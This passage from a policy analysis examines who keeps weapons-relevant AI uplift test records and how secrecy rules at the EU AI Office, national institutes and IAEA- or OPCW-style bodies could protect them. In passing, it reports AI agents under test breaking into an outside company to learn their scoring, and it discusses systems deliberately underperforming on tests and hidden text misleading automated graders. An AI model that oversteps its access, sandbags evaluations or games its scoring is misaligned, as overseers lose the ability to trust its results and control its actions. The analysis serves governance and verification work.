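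Signatories normally have to hire independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. The evaluators may work with the version of a model that has the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Their files could therefore contain highly dangerous transcripts. Evaluators must have suitable information security and, if they need access to commercial secrets, agree to protect them. The Code does not separately require them to protect information that could help a weapons maker.

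Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret from the developer. Under the Code, a developer may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model or what it answers without the evaluators' express permission.

Contracts between developers and evaluators are generally not public. For example, it is not publicly known whether Deloitte had to destroy the plans it graded in Anthropic's uplift trial, or what it would owe if one leaked.

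### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models before and after release, mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2024 it published results for five models on chemistry and biology questions but identified the models only by colour. Readers could see how much AI systems in general knew without learning which one to choose.

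The institute's staff are civil servants, and Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks by civil servants a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act covers, among other things, information whose disclosure would probably lead to an offence, which seems to include a transcript that could help someone build a weapon. Unlike OPCW inspectors, British officials have no international immunity that must be waived before they can be prosecuted.

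The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Under federal law, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. That law would protect a developer's elicitation methods better than a dangerous answer from a model that contains nothing the developer owns.

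The full agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether a developer could stop CAISI from passing its results to an intelligence agency or an allied government.

CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI had no contract with DeepSeek requiring it to keep the results secret. An institute can therefore hold sensitive findings about a rival country's system without having any obligation to that country.

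### What the AI Office receives

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Under the Code, such a developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, so the report should include weapons-related results.

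The report must give all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and how the model's scores compare with human scores. The AI Office therefore learns enough about a test's design to question a reassuring score, but it may not receive the tasks themselves.

For each relevant test, the developer also provides at least five random samples of what testers asked and what the model answered. It must also include any transcripts that strongly influenced its view of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

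If 5% of the transcripts from a test contain dangerous help, five random samples have only about a 23% chance of including at least one such transcript, whereas 60 samples would have about a 95% chance. The developer also draws the samples itself, and the Code does not specify how the AI Office could check that the choice was random. The developer could use public random numbers, as the statistician did in the 2025 laboratory trial.

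A model could also be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives its test results. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must provide an interim report without delay, but this needs to contain only its reasons for going ahead with the release and any major changes in the wider risks.

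Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and normally every six months for their most capable models. They must also keep more detailed test records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request.

The public gets only a summary of the report, which signatories publish if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make safeguards easier to defeat.

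### What a developer may leave out

A developer may not redact the copy it sends to the AI Office unless a national security law requires it to. That exception could be important for weapons tests because the US Atomic Energy Act automatically restricts most information about nuclear weapon design, whoever produces it. An American company that tested its model on nuclear weapon design could be barred from sending the transcripts to the AI Office.

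A government could also use the exception to control what the AI Office learns, by classifying its companies' test results. Managed access under the IAEA's Additional Protocol must still allow the agency to provide credible assurance, but the Code's redaction clause has no such condition. It also does not define "national security laws", so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether export controls count.

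The AI Office may never receive a report on a system a company keeps for its own use. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 was still in testing.

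The Code partly fills this gap, because signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and a rival government would probably worry most about systems that a company or its government never intended to sell.

### Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges everyone who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, and the Code confirms that this duty covers model reports. Recital 167, in the Act's preamble, lists the main interests at stake, including trade secrets and other business information, effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.

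Because Article 78 covers public security, an official could refuse to disclose a dangerous transcript even if the developer had no objection. This is an advantage over rules written mainly for the owner of a secret. But Article 78 does not divide information into levels or explain what to do when two of the interests it protects conflict. The EU has a separate four-level classification system, from RESTRICTED to TOP SECRET, but it is unknown whether the AI Office uses it for model reports.

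As adopted in 2024, Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion is a sensible default for uplift transcripts because deleted files cannot leak, whereas the OPCW keeps information classified indefinitely by default. The AI Office loses little by deleting its copy while the developer still has to keep its own detailed records.

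The OPCW's rule on routine distribution gives every member government copies of declarations, but Article 78 does not give every EU government a copy of each model report. Some information can still reach EU governments, because national authorities investigating a high-risk AI system can ask the AI Office about the model the system uses, and the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before evaluating a model.

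Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It does not require the developer's consent. The AI Office could therefore lawfully send uplift results to Britain, or in theory even to China, under such an arrangement. No arrangement for this purpose appears to have been made public.

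Companies could also use secrecy claims to resist the AI Office. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that Article 78 protects legitimate trade secrets, but secrecy claims can make the Act harder to enforce. When the AI Office requests information, it can reasonably reply that Article 78 obliges it to protect whatever it receives.

### After a leak in Brussels

Article 78 sets no procedure for investigating leaks and no penalty for them, so the EU's general rules would apply. The EU's founding treaties forbid officials to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave. The Commission can discipline or dismiss an official who discloses them. As at the OPCW, officials have immunity for what they do in their work, and the Commission would have to waive that immunity before a national court could prosecute them.

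Unlike the OPCW, the EU must compensate people for damage that its staff cause in their work. In 1985 the European Court of Justice applied this rule to the case of Stanley Adams, a former executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In the 1970s Adams had secretly given the Commission evidence that his employer was breaking competition law. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The court ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses and held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him.

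Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now has a special channel for whistleblowers. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about serious risks. A tester who believed a company had understated an uplift result could therefore report this to the Office without going to the press. This is closer to what Whelan lacked at the OPCW, although a complaint about the AI Office itself would have to go elsewhere.

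There appear to be no publicly known leaks of model reports, but this is weak evidence that the AI Office's protection of them works, because the office opened only in 2024.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began using them within weeks. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to 虎嗅网, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August, which may explain the difference.

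The requests came in two sets. Mondaq reports that one covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. On 11 October, عرب 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

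Virkkunen did not name the recipients when she first confirmed the requests to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A later cash.ch report, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. It quotes her as saying that the risks are mainly in cybersecurity for now, though she warned that powerful models could later help people develop biological weapons. The questions are not public, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell whether the Commission asked for uplift results.

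A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or make the company withdraw it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a company's model itself if the company's answers are insufficient. The office can also test a model to investigate a serious risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help.

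Detailed rules on these evaluations came into force on 10 August. The Commission must specify how the developer must give access to the model, according to EUR-Lex. The law firm CMS reported that the draft mentioned access to source code, parameters and the computers that run the model, which is much more than a test record.

The same rules cover how the Commission protects confidential information and how a company facing a fine can see the file on its case, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The right to see the file addresses one of the OPCW's failures in Whelan's case, but it could create a new risk if the file contained outside experts' unpublished test questions.

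etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Once the facilities are running, the AI Office could hold complete records of its own tests as well as the summaries and samples that companies send. The Commission has not said which models it will test there or whether it will run uplift tests.

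### The holders compared

| Holder | Legal basis | Material held | Onward sharing | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ownership of the model, contracts with staff; AI Act duties for models on the EU market | The whole record of its own tests, and the model | Mostly its own choice, apart from legal duties to report | Dismissal of the employee or a lawsuit |
| Contracted evaluator | Contract with the developer | Unknown; may include tasks, transcripts and grading notes | Unknown in most cases | Probably a lawsuit; terms unknown |
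| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly voluntary agreements | Records of its own tests; anything else unknown | Publishes some results; rules on private sharing unknown | Up to two years in prison if the Official Secrets Act applies |
| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements; none needed for models anyone can download | Records of its own tests; anything else unknown | Publishes some results; rules on private sharing unknown | Up to a year in prison and dismissal for disclosing trade secrets |
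| EU AI Office | AI Act, with the Code for companies that sign it | Results, descriptions of tasks and methods, sample transcripts | Possible within the EU and with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement | Discipline for staff; the EU may owe compensation |

### Joint tests by national institutes

The national institutes also test models together. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members included Britain and the United States but not China.

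In the network's first joint test, several institutes ran the same exercises on a Meta model to compare its general knowledge, accuracy and performance in different languages. The second examined the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The third checked whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

The institutes published their methods and findings. None of these three tests measured uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it is unknown whether members have exchanged such results privately. The first test showed one obstacle to such an exchange. Small differences in how institutes set up the same exercise could change the score, so two governments that shared only their headline uplift results might disagree simply because their testers had used different prompts.

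Britain and the United States have gone further. In November 2024 their AI safety institutes published a joint report on an Anthropic model they had tested before its release, and a month later they did the same for OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biological capabilities. This is the clearest known case of two governments working together on weapons-relevant results, but the two are close allies and the developers had agreed. It is unclear how much of the underlying record each institute showed the other.

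### Voluntary pledges in the United States

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could read a full test record without taking a copy away, much as inspectors read papers at a chemical plant. It is unclear whether the pledges cover uplift tests, or whether the evaluators could report what they found to a government.

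Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might need to see uplift results to check a company's controls, but the accord does not appear to create a body to hold those results or let governments exchange them.

### The US–China dialogue

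The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange would take place by November.

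Before that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He did not mention exchanging results. Shared methods would help each country interpret the other's results if they ever exchanged them, but could also make the tests easier to cheat.

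Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump said minimal safeguards would be positive but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The most specific result, which Bessent described the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these statements provides for the exchange or custody of uplift results.

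The incident channel could still carry a test result in an emergency. If American testers found that a Chinese model anyone could download gave strong help with a biological weapon, Washington might want to warn Beijing quickly. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but quotes an investor who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Beijing would probably ask for proof, and American officials would have to decide whether to send the test transcripts.

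## Whether an international AI body could hold uplift results under similar rules

If governments trusted an international body with test results, American officials could show it the transcripts, and Chinese officials could ask it whether the warning was sound. Researchers have proposed such bodies since 2023, often modelled on the IAEA. Much of the detailed work is about inspecting computer chips and data centres, with less on who would keep a dangerous test result.

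### What the proposals say about secrecy

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would set safety standards for advanced AI and might check whether countries follow them. Countries could report on themselves, or inspectors could visit large data centres, an approach the paper compares in part to IAEA safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect some governments to fear that inspections would reveal state secrets to adversaries. They think security procedures could only partly solve this, and suggest that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection without revealing secrets.

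Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first nuclear arms agreements with the United States because it feared espionage, but the two countries later inspected each other's missile bases. Baker concludes that the secrecy problems of an AI treaty would be manageable too, provided researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips.

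Baker also quotes an IAEA report claiming that the agency had never had a substantiated leak of safeguards information, or even a complaint about one from an inspected government. The claim about complaints was out of date by 2023, since Iran had been complaining for years. Baker's plan also deals with an easier problem than measuring uplift. A tamper-evident log of chip activity might show whether a country had trained a large AI system without anyone reading the system's answers, but it can't show how much those answers help a novice.

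Under some proposals, an international AI body would not hold test records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. Those bodies mostly check whether countries have adopted good regulations. A similar AI body could review how a national institute runs its uplift tests without seeing a transcript. It would have little to leak, but it could not tell a rival much about a particular AI system.

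Wasil and colleagues' *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also uses the IAEA as a case study and points out that the agency can report a violation but cannot punish it. A related paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), suggests sending international inspectors to AI companies to check, among other things, that they run their safety tests properly.

These papers mostly treat secrecy as protection for whoever owns the information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which analyses more than 20 ways to check compliance, calls a method "confidentiality-preserving" if it protects companies' intellectual property, state secrets and personal data. A transcript that explains a step in making a weapon might contain none of these, so an AI body would need a broader definition.

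### A draft treaty with rules on test results

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft borrows from both the IAEA's rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

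Article XIII of the draft would let the coalition's technical body require tests of AI systems. Its own officials would run them on its premises or in monitored data centres. Member governments might learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results, but they could not access another country's AI system without the system owner's permission. This is close to the IAEA's practice of reporting conclusions.

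Article X, however, requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces that is relevant to compliance, unfiltered. If that includes test records, the United States would receive the transcripts of a test on a Chinese system, while Britain would receive a summary. The two articles would need to be reconciled before they could be used to protect uplift results.

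The draft also lets the body's Director-General share details with governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. This exception could help in an emergency, but it gives one person a great deal of discretion. Neither article sets classification levels for test results. Article X makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation, but neither article does the same for leaking a transcript.

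Scher and colleagues say that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but immunity and gaps in national law weaken that threat.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that anyone proposing an AI inspection system must specify what it would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how the response would escalate. For an uplift test, the attestation should be narrow. A body could reasonably attest that a particular version of a system showed uplift below a certain level in a particular test, but not that the system was safe.

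### One test record in three systems

Suppose Country A tests its best AI system on 100 graduates. Of the 50 who work without it, 10 succeed, and of the 50 who have it, 12 succeed. The measured uplift is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −12 to +20. Country A reports that it found no clear uplift.

Country A's rival, Country B, suspects that the graders marked useful answers as failures or that Country A secretly told its AI system to perform badly.

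If the AI body copied the OPCW's routine distribution and treated the whole record as a declaration, every member would receive the tasks, transcripts and grading notes. Country B's experts could regrade all the answers and see from the margin of error that the test might have missed an uplift of 20 points. This would probably settle the argument about the graders, but not whether the system had underperformed on purpose, which is rarely clear from transcripts.

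A leak from any member government would expose everything in the record. The body could reduce this risk by circulating only the main result, the margin of error and the test design. Country B could still see that the test was too small, but it would have to trust the graders.

Under the IAEA's approach, the Secretariat would keep the record and tell members that it had found "no indication of significant uplift". Country B could study the body's general methods and ask the Secretariat questions, but could verify almost nothing about this test. A leak from a government would expose only the conclusion, while a leak from the Secretariat would be much worse because the Secretariat would probably hold transcripts from many countries' tests.

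The body could address suspicion of the graders by running the test itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. Country B would then have to trust the body's staff instead of Country A's. The body and Country B would still depend on Country A to supply the real system without hidden instructions.

In the remaining design, the record stays on the developer's premises, where inspectors read it. The IAEA has long relied on records kept this way. Its 1965 rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, require states to keep accounting and operating records for at least two years so that inspectors can audit them.

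Inspectors could choose transcripts at random, question the graders and ask the developer to repeat part of the test while they watched. They could also enter their own prompts, which would give them a better chance of catching a system that was underperforming. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not exist yet, but that more physical access can often take their place.

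Country B would not see the record. It would have to rely on inspectors it had helped choose, who could not tell it everything they had read. A leak by an inspector would expose notes and whatever the inspector remembered. The full record could still leak from the developer, as it can today.

The main weakness of this design is that Country A controls the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ways to evade inspectors, such as hiding code or moving the work to an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. Inspectors could read every file at the registered company without learning about the unregistered organisation.

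On balance, reading on site suits transcripts and grading notes best, because a sceptic can examine the evidence without creating another copy. The body could also distribute the headline result, the margin of error and the test design more widely.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Every additional recipient of a file is another possible source of a leak. If each of *n* recipients has a probability *p* of leaking the file in a given year, and their leaks are independent, the probability that all of them keep it secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

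P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses a value of 0.1% for *p*. This number is invented, since nobody knows how often governments leak files of this kind.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2, such as the United States and China | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 10, such as a small inspection team | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 35, the size of the IAEA Board | 3.4% | 29.5% |
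| 193, the membership of the OPCW | 17.6% | 85.5% |

The ten-year column matters most for transcripts because they stay sensitive that long. Sending a transcript to 193 governments makes a leak likely in the long run, even if each government is very careful.

Governments are not equally careful. If one recipient had a 10% chance of leaking in a year and all the others had a 0.1% chance, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 13% with 35 recipients and 26% with 193. A small group with one careless member can be nearly as risky as a large group whose members are all careful.

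Leaks are not fully independent either. If all the governments download the file from the same website, one stolen password could expose it even if no government makes a separate mistake. The calculation also leaves out the Secretariat and the developer, and it counts each government as one recipient even if hundreds of its officials can open the file.

Limiting the number of recipients does not solve every problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might send full records to only two governments, but those two have the most to gain from studying each other's AI systems, and they could do so using the records they receive, without any leak.

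### What the secrecy rules presuppose

The OPCW and the IAEA can enforce their secrecy rules, to the extent that they do, because they have legal powers, staff and money. An AI body would need at least six things before it could use similar rules.

An international AI body would need a treaty to hold uplift results under similar rules, because a voluntary pledge gives a government little protection if another government misuses its secrets. A treaty may be difficult to reach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a common criticism that countries lack the agreement about AI's dangers that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues in response that the leading countries do largely agree that advanced AI could threaten national security. That agreement may be enough to start talks, but governments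 could still refuse to show one another their test results.

Ho and colleagues suggest incentives such as giving members access to advanced AI or computing power and restricting imports of AI from countries that do not meet the standards. Another incentive could follow a nuclear precedent. According to Baker, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Nuclear-armed states eased this concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The countries with the best AI systems could similarly offer to be tested first.

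The treaty should leave technical details to rules that members can change quickly. Baker found that the IAEA adopted some improvements by majority vote, but improvements that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. A rule about storing transcripts could become outdated much faster than a rule about storing uranium accounts.

The body and its staff would need legal immunity. Otherwise, a country they visited could arrest an inspector and seize her notes, and a court could order the body to hand over its files. Immunity would also make it harder to prosecute an employee who leaks, so the treaty should specify when the body must lift it.

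Staff would also need vetting that rival governments accept. Security clearances are normally national, and an American clearance would not reassure China. Scher and colleagues propose that the inspected government and the government requesting the inspection must both approve the team for special inspections of suspicious sites. This is fair to both sides, but either could delay an inspection by rejecting candidates.

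The body would need secure premises and computers with no internet connection. If it ran its own tests, it would also need enough computing power to run the most advanced AI systems, and a way to erase each system afterwards. Reading records at developers' sites would require much less equipment.

How much funding the body needs depends heavily on which of these jobs it does. Baker puts the 2020 verification budget of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which runs a worldwide network of sensors, at about $100 million. An archive of test records would cost far less, but repeating an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people for every major AI system would not.

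Finally, member states must be able to make private developers hand over test records, because a government cannot promise to share records that it has no legal power to obtain. The European Union can now demand them, but the British and American institutes depend mainly on voluntary agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each country to have an agency that can penalise people who carry out banned research. An uplift agreement would need a similar agency in each country, with the power to demand test records.

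Money and buildings are probably the easiest of these to arrange. Legal power over developers is harder to arrange because it could require new laws in the countries whose companies have the most to lose.

### Rival staff and a central archive

A government might refuse to let a rival's citizens read its test records, even if they had signed secrecy agreements. Arms inspection rules have dealt with this problem by limiting what inspectors can see. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. The inspected country also typically escorted inspectors and checked their equipment.

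A transcript cannot be covered in the same way, because a grader has to read an answer to judge it. But a weapons expert from a country with advanced laboratories probably knows most of the dangerous science already, and would learn more about how strong a rival's AI system is and which prompts bring out its abilities. The body could give rival experts the answers to grade but withhold the prompts and the system's name, and let experts from other countries review those. This would work less well if the answers revealed which system had written them.

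Intelligence services and criminals would both want to break into a central archive, because it would show which AI systems give the most help and with which tasks. The AI systems themselves could also be a threat. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into an outside company the previous month, apparently to learn how they were scored.

The best protection is for the body to leave the records with the developers and keep only the headline results and a digital fingerprint of each record. A thief who broke in would then find no transcripts, though the developers' own copies would still be targets, as they are now.

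This leaves the evidence with the developer under suspicion. If the developer deleted its transcripts, the fingerprints would prove that the files had existed but not what they contained. Under the treaty, missing records could count as a failed test, which would give developers a strong reason to preserve them.

### Leaks that nobody can reverse

Nobody can take back weapon instructions once they leak, so critics could reasonably conclude that an international body should never hold such material, however good its rules are.

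One answer is to test with harmless substitutes, as the 2025 laboratory trial did. An AI body could use substitutes for most tests and reserve dangerous tasks for systems that came close to a limit. But results on the substitutes might overstate or understate how well a system would do on the real tasks.

The body should also prepare for a leak. If a transcript leaked, the developer could block similar requests and governments could watch for people trying to use the instructions. These steps could reduce the harm, but only if warnings went out quickly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A leaked transcript would need an even faster response.

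These measures make on-site reading easier to defend, but they do not justify sending transcripts to every member. With 193 recipients, the body should expect a leak.

### Conclusions that outsiders cannot check

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of an "IAEA for AI". It argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors can count or the uranium they can measure. An AI agency could therefore copy the IAEA's structure and still lack the physical evidence that makes the IAEA's conclusions credible.

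This is a serious problem for a body that publishes only conclusions. The comparison may be slightly too harsh, though, because an uplift test does count how many participants succeed with and without the AI system. Another team can repeat the test and check for a similar result, although results will vary more than measurements of uranium.

The body could also check whether its test works by giving some participants an old AI system known to be weak and others a system known to help. If results did not differ between the two groups, a reassuring result for a new system would mean very little. The OPCW checks laboratories in a similar way by including control samples. Governments could see the results for the known systems without seeing any participants' answers.

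Automated readers might also help, in line with the suggestion by Ho and colleagues. Two rival governments could agree on an AI system to read all the transcripts in a sealed room and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the graders had marked any clearly useful answers as failures. Only the answer would leave the room. Both governments would have to trust the system, and someone could hide text in a transcript to mislead it, so human inspectors should check a sample.

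None of this would reliably expose an AI system that underperformed on purpose. Inspectors with direct access could compare its answers with its abilities in related subjects, but they might only be able to report that they found no sign of deception.

An international AI body would also need to reach conclusions faster than the IAEA does. Baker notes that by 2021, 132 countries had accepted the IAEA's strongest standard inspection rules, but the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes wait for an answer because building a weapon usually takes years. An AI body that took two years to reach a conclusion would often be reporting on a system that nobody used any more.

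### Staff who disagree

Secrecy could also hide disagreement among the testers, as the dispute over the OPCW's Douma report shows. The body could publish the number of graders who disagreed and how far their scores differed, without describing any answer. If it reported that four graders found no significant uplift and one did, governments would know where to ask questions. Publishing the disagreement could embarrass the body and give an accused government an argument to exploit, but a leaked complaint would probably do more damage.

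Dissenters also need somewhere to take their complaints. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels contract terms that would silence them and requires member states to offer them asylum. These protections are much stronger than the OPCW's. But they cover people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction, so a grader who accused the body of honest but poor testing might not qualify. An AI treaty should cover such complaints and let independent reviewers hear them.

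### The failed biological weapons protocol

Governments have already tried to apply the chemical secrecy rules to another field, biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations, and an organisation to carry them out.

*Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) compared the draft's secrecy rules with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and found them generally similar. The draft had the same need-to-know rule, gave states the same kind of control over classification and set up a similar Confidentiality Commission. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and by February 2000 only ten sets of brackets remained in the secrecy rules, which suggests that agreeing on the text was not the hard part.

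The negotiators did make some changes, mostly towards more secrecy:

| Subject | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreements with staff | Last until five years after the employee leaves | Have no time limit |
| Clearing staff to read a state's files | The state gets 30 days' notice | The state has 30 days to refuse |
| Log of who reads confidential files | Not specified in the Confidentiality Annex | Kept for ten years |
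| Statements to the press, talks and articles by staff | Not covered in the Confidentiality Annex | Need the Director-General's approval if related to the organisation's work |

An AI body could usefully copy the unlimited secrecy agreements and the ten-year log. The right to refuse staff is riskier, because a government could use it to keep every critical expert away from its records. The limits on public statements would make it even harder for a dissenting tester to be heard.

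Pearson and Sims saw signs that the draft was becoming too detailed and could constrain the new organisation unnecessarily, but they thought its general rule on collecting and protecting information would let the organisation work effectively.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed and the protocol never took effect, although many other governments still wanted an agreement.

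This one failure does not prove that the secrecy rules were bad, since the American government of the time was sceptical of several arms control agreements and might have rejected the protocol whatever the rules said. But its two complaints reinforced each other, because a company or government has little reason to risk its secrets for an inspection it expects to prove nothing.

Biological inspections were especially open to this criticism. A chemical inspector can often test a sample for a listed chemical. But a laboratory making vaccines may use much the same equipment and organisms as one preparing a weapon, so an inspector could see everything in the building and still be unsure of its purpose.

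Uplift tests could fail for the same reason if governments believe that an AI system can easily hide what it knows. Negotiators would then find it hard to win support for even the strictest secrecy rules. Before asking governments to hand over their records, negotiators would need to show that the tests can detect dangerous help, perhaps by trying them on AI systems whose abilities are already known.
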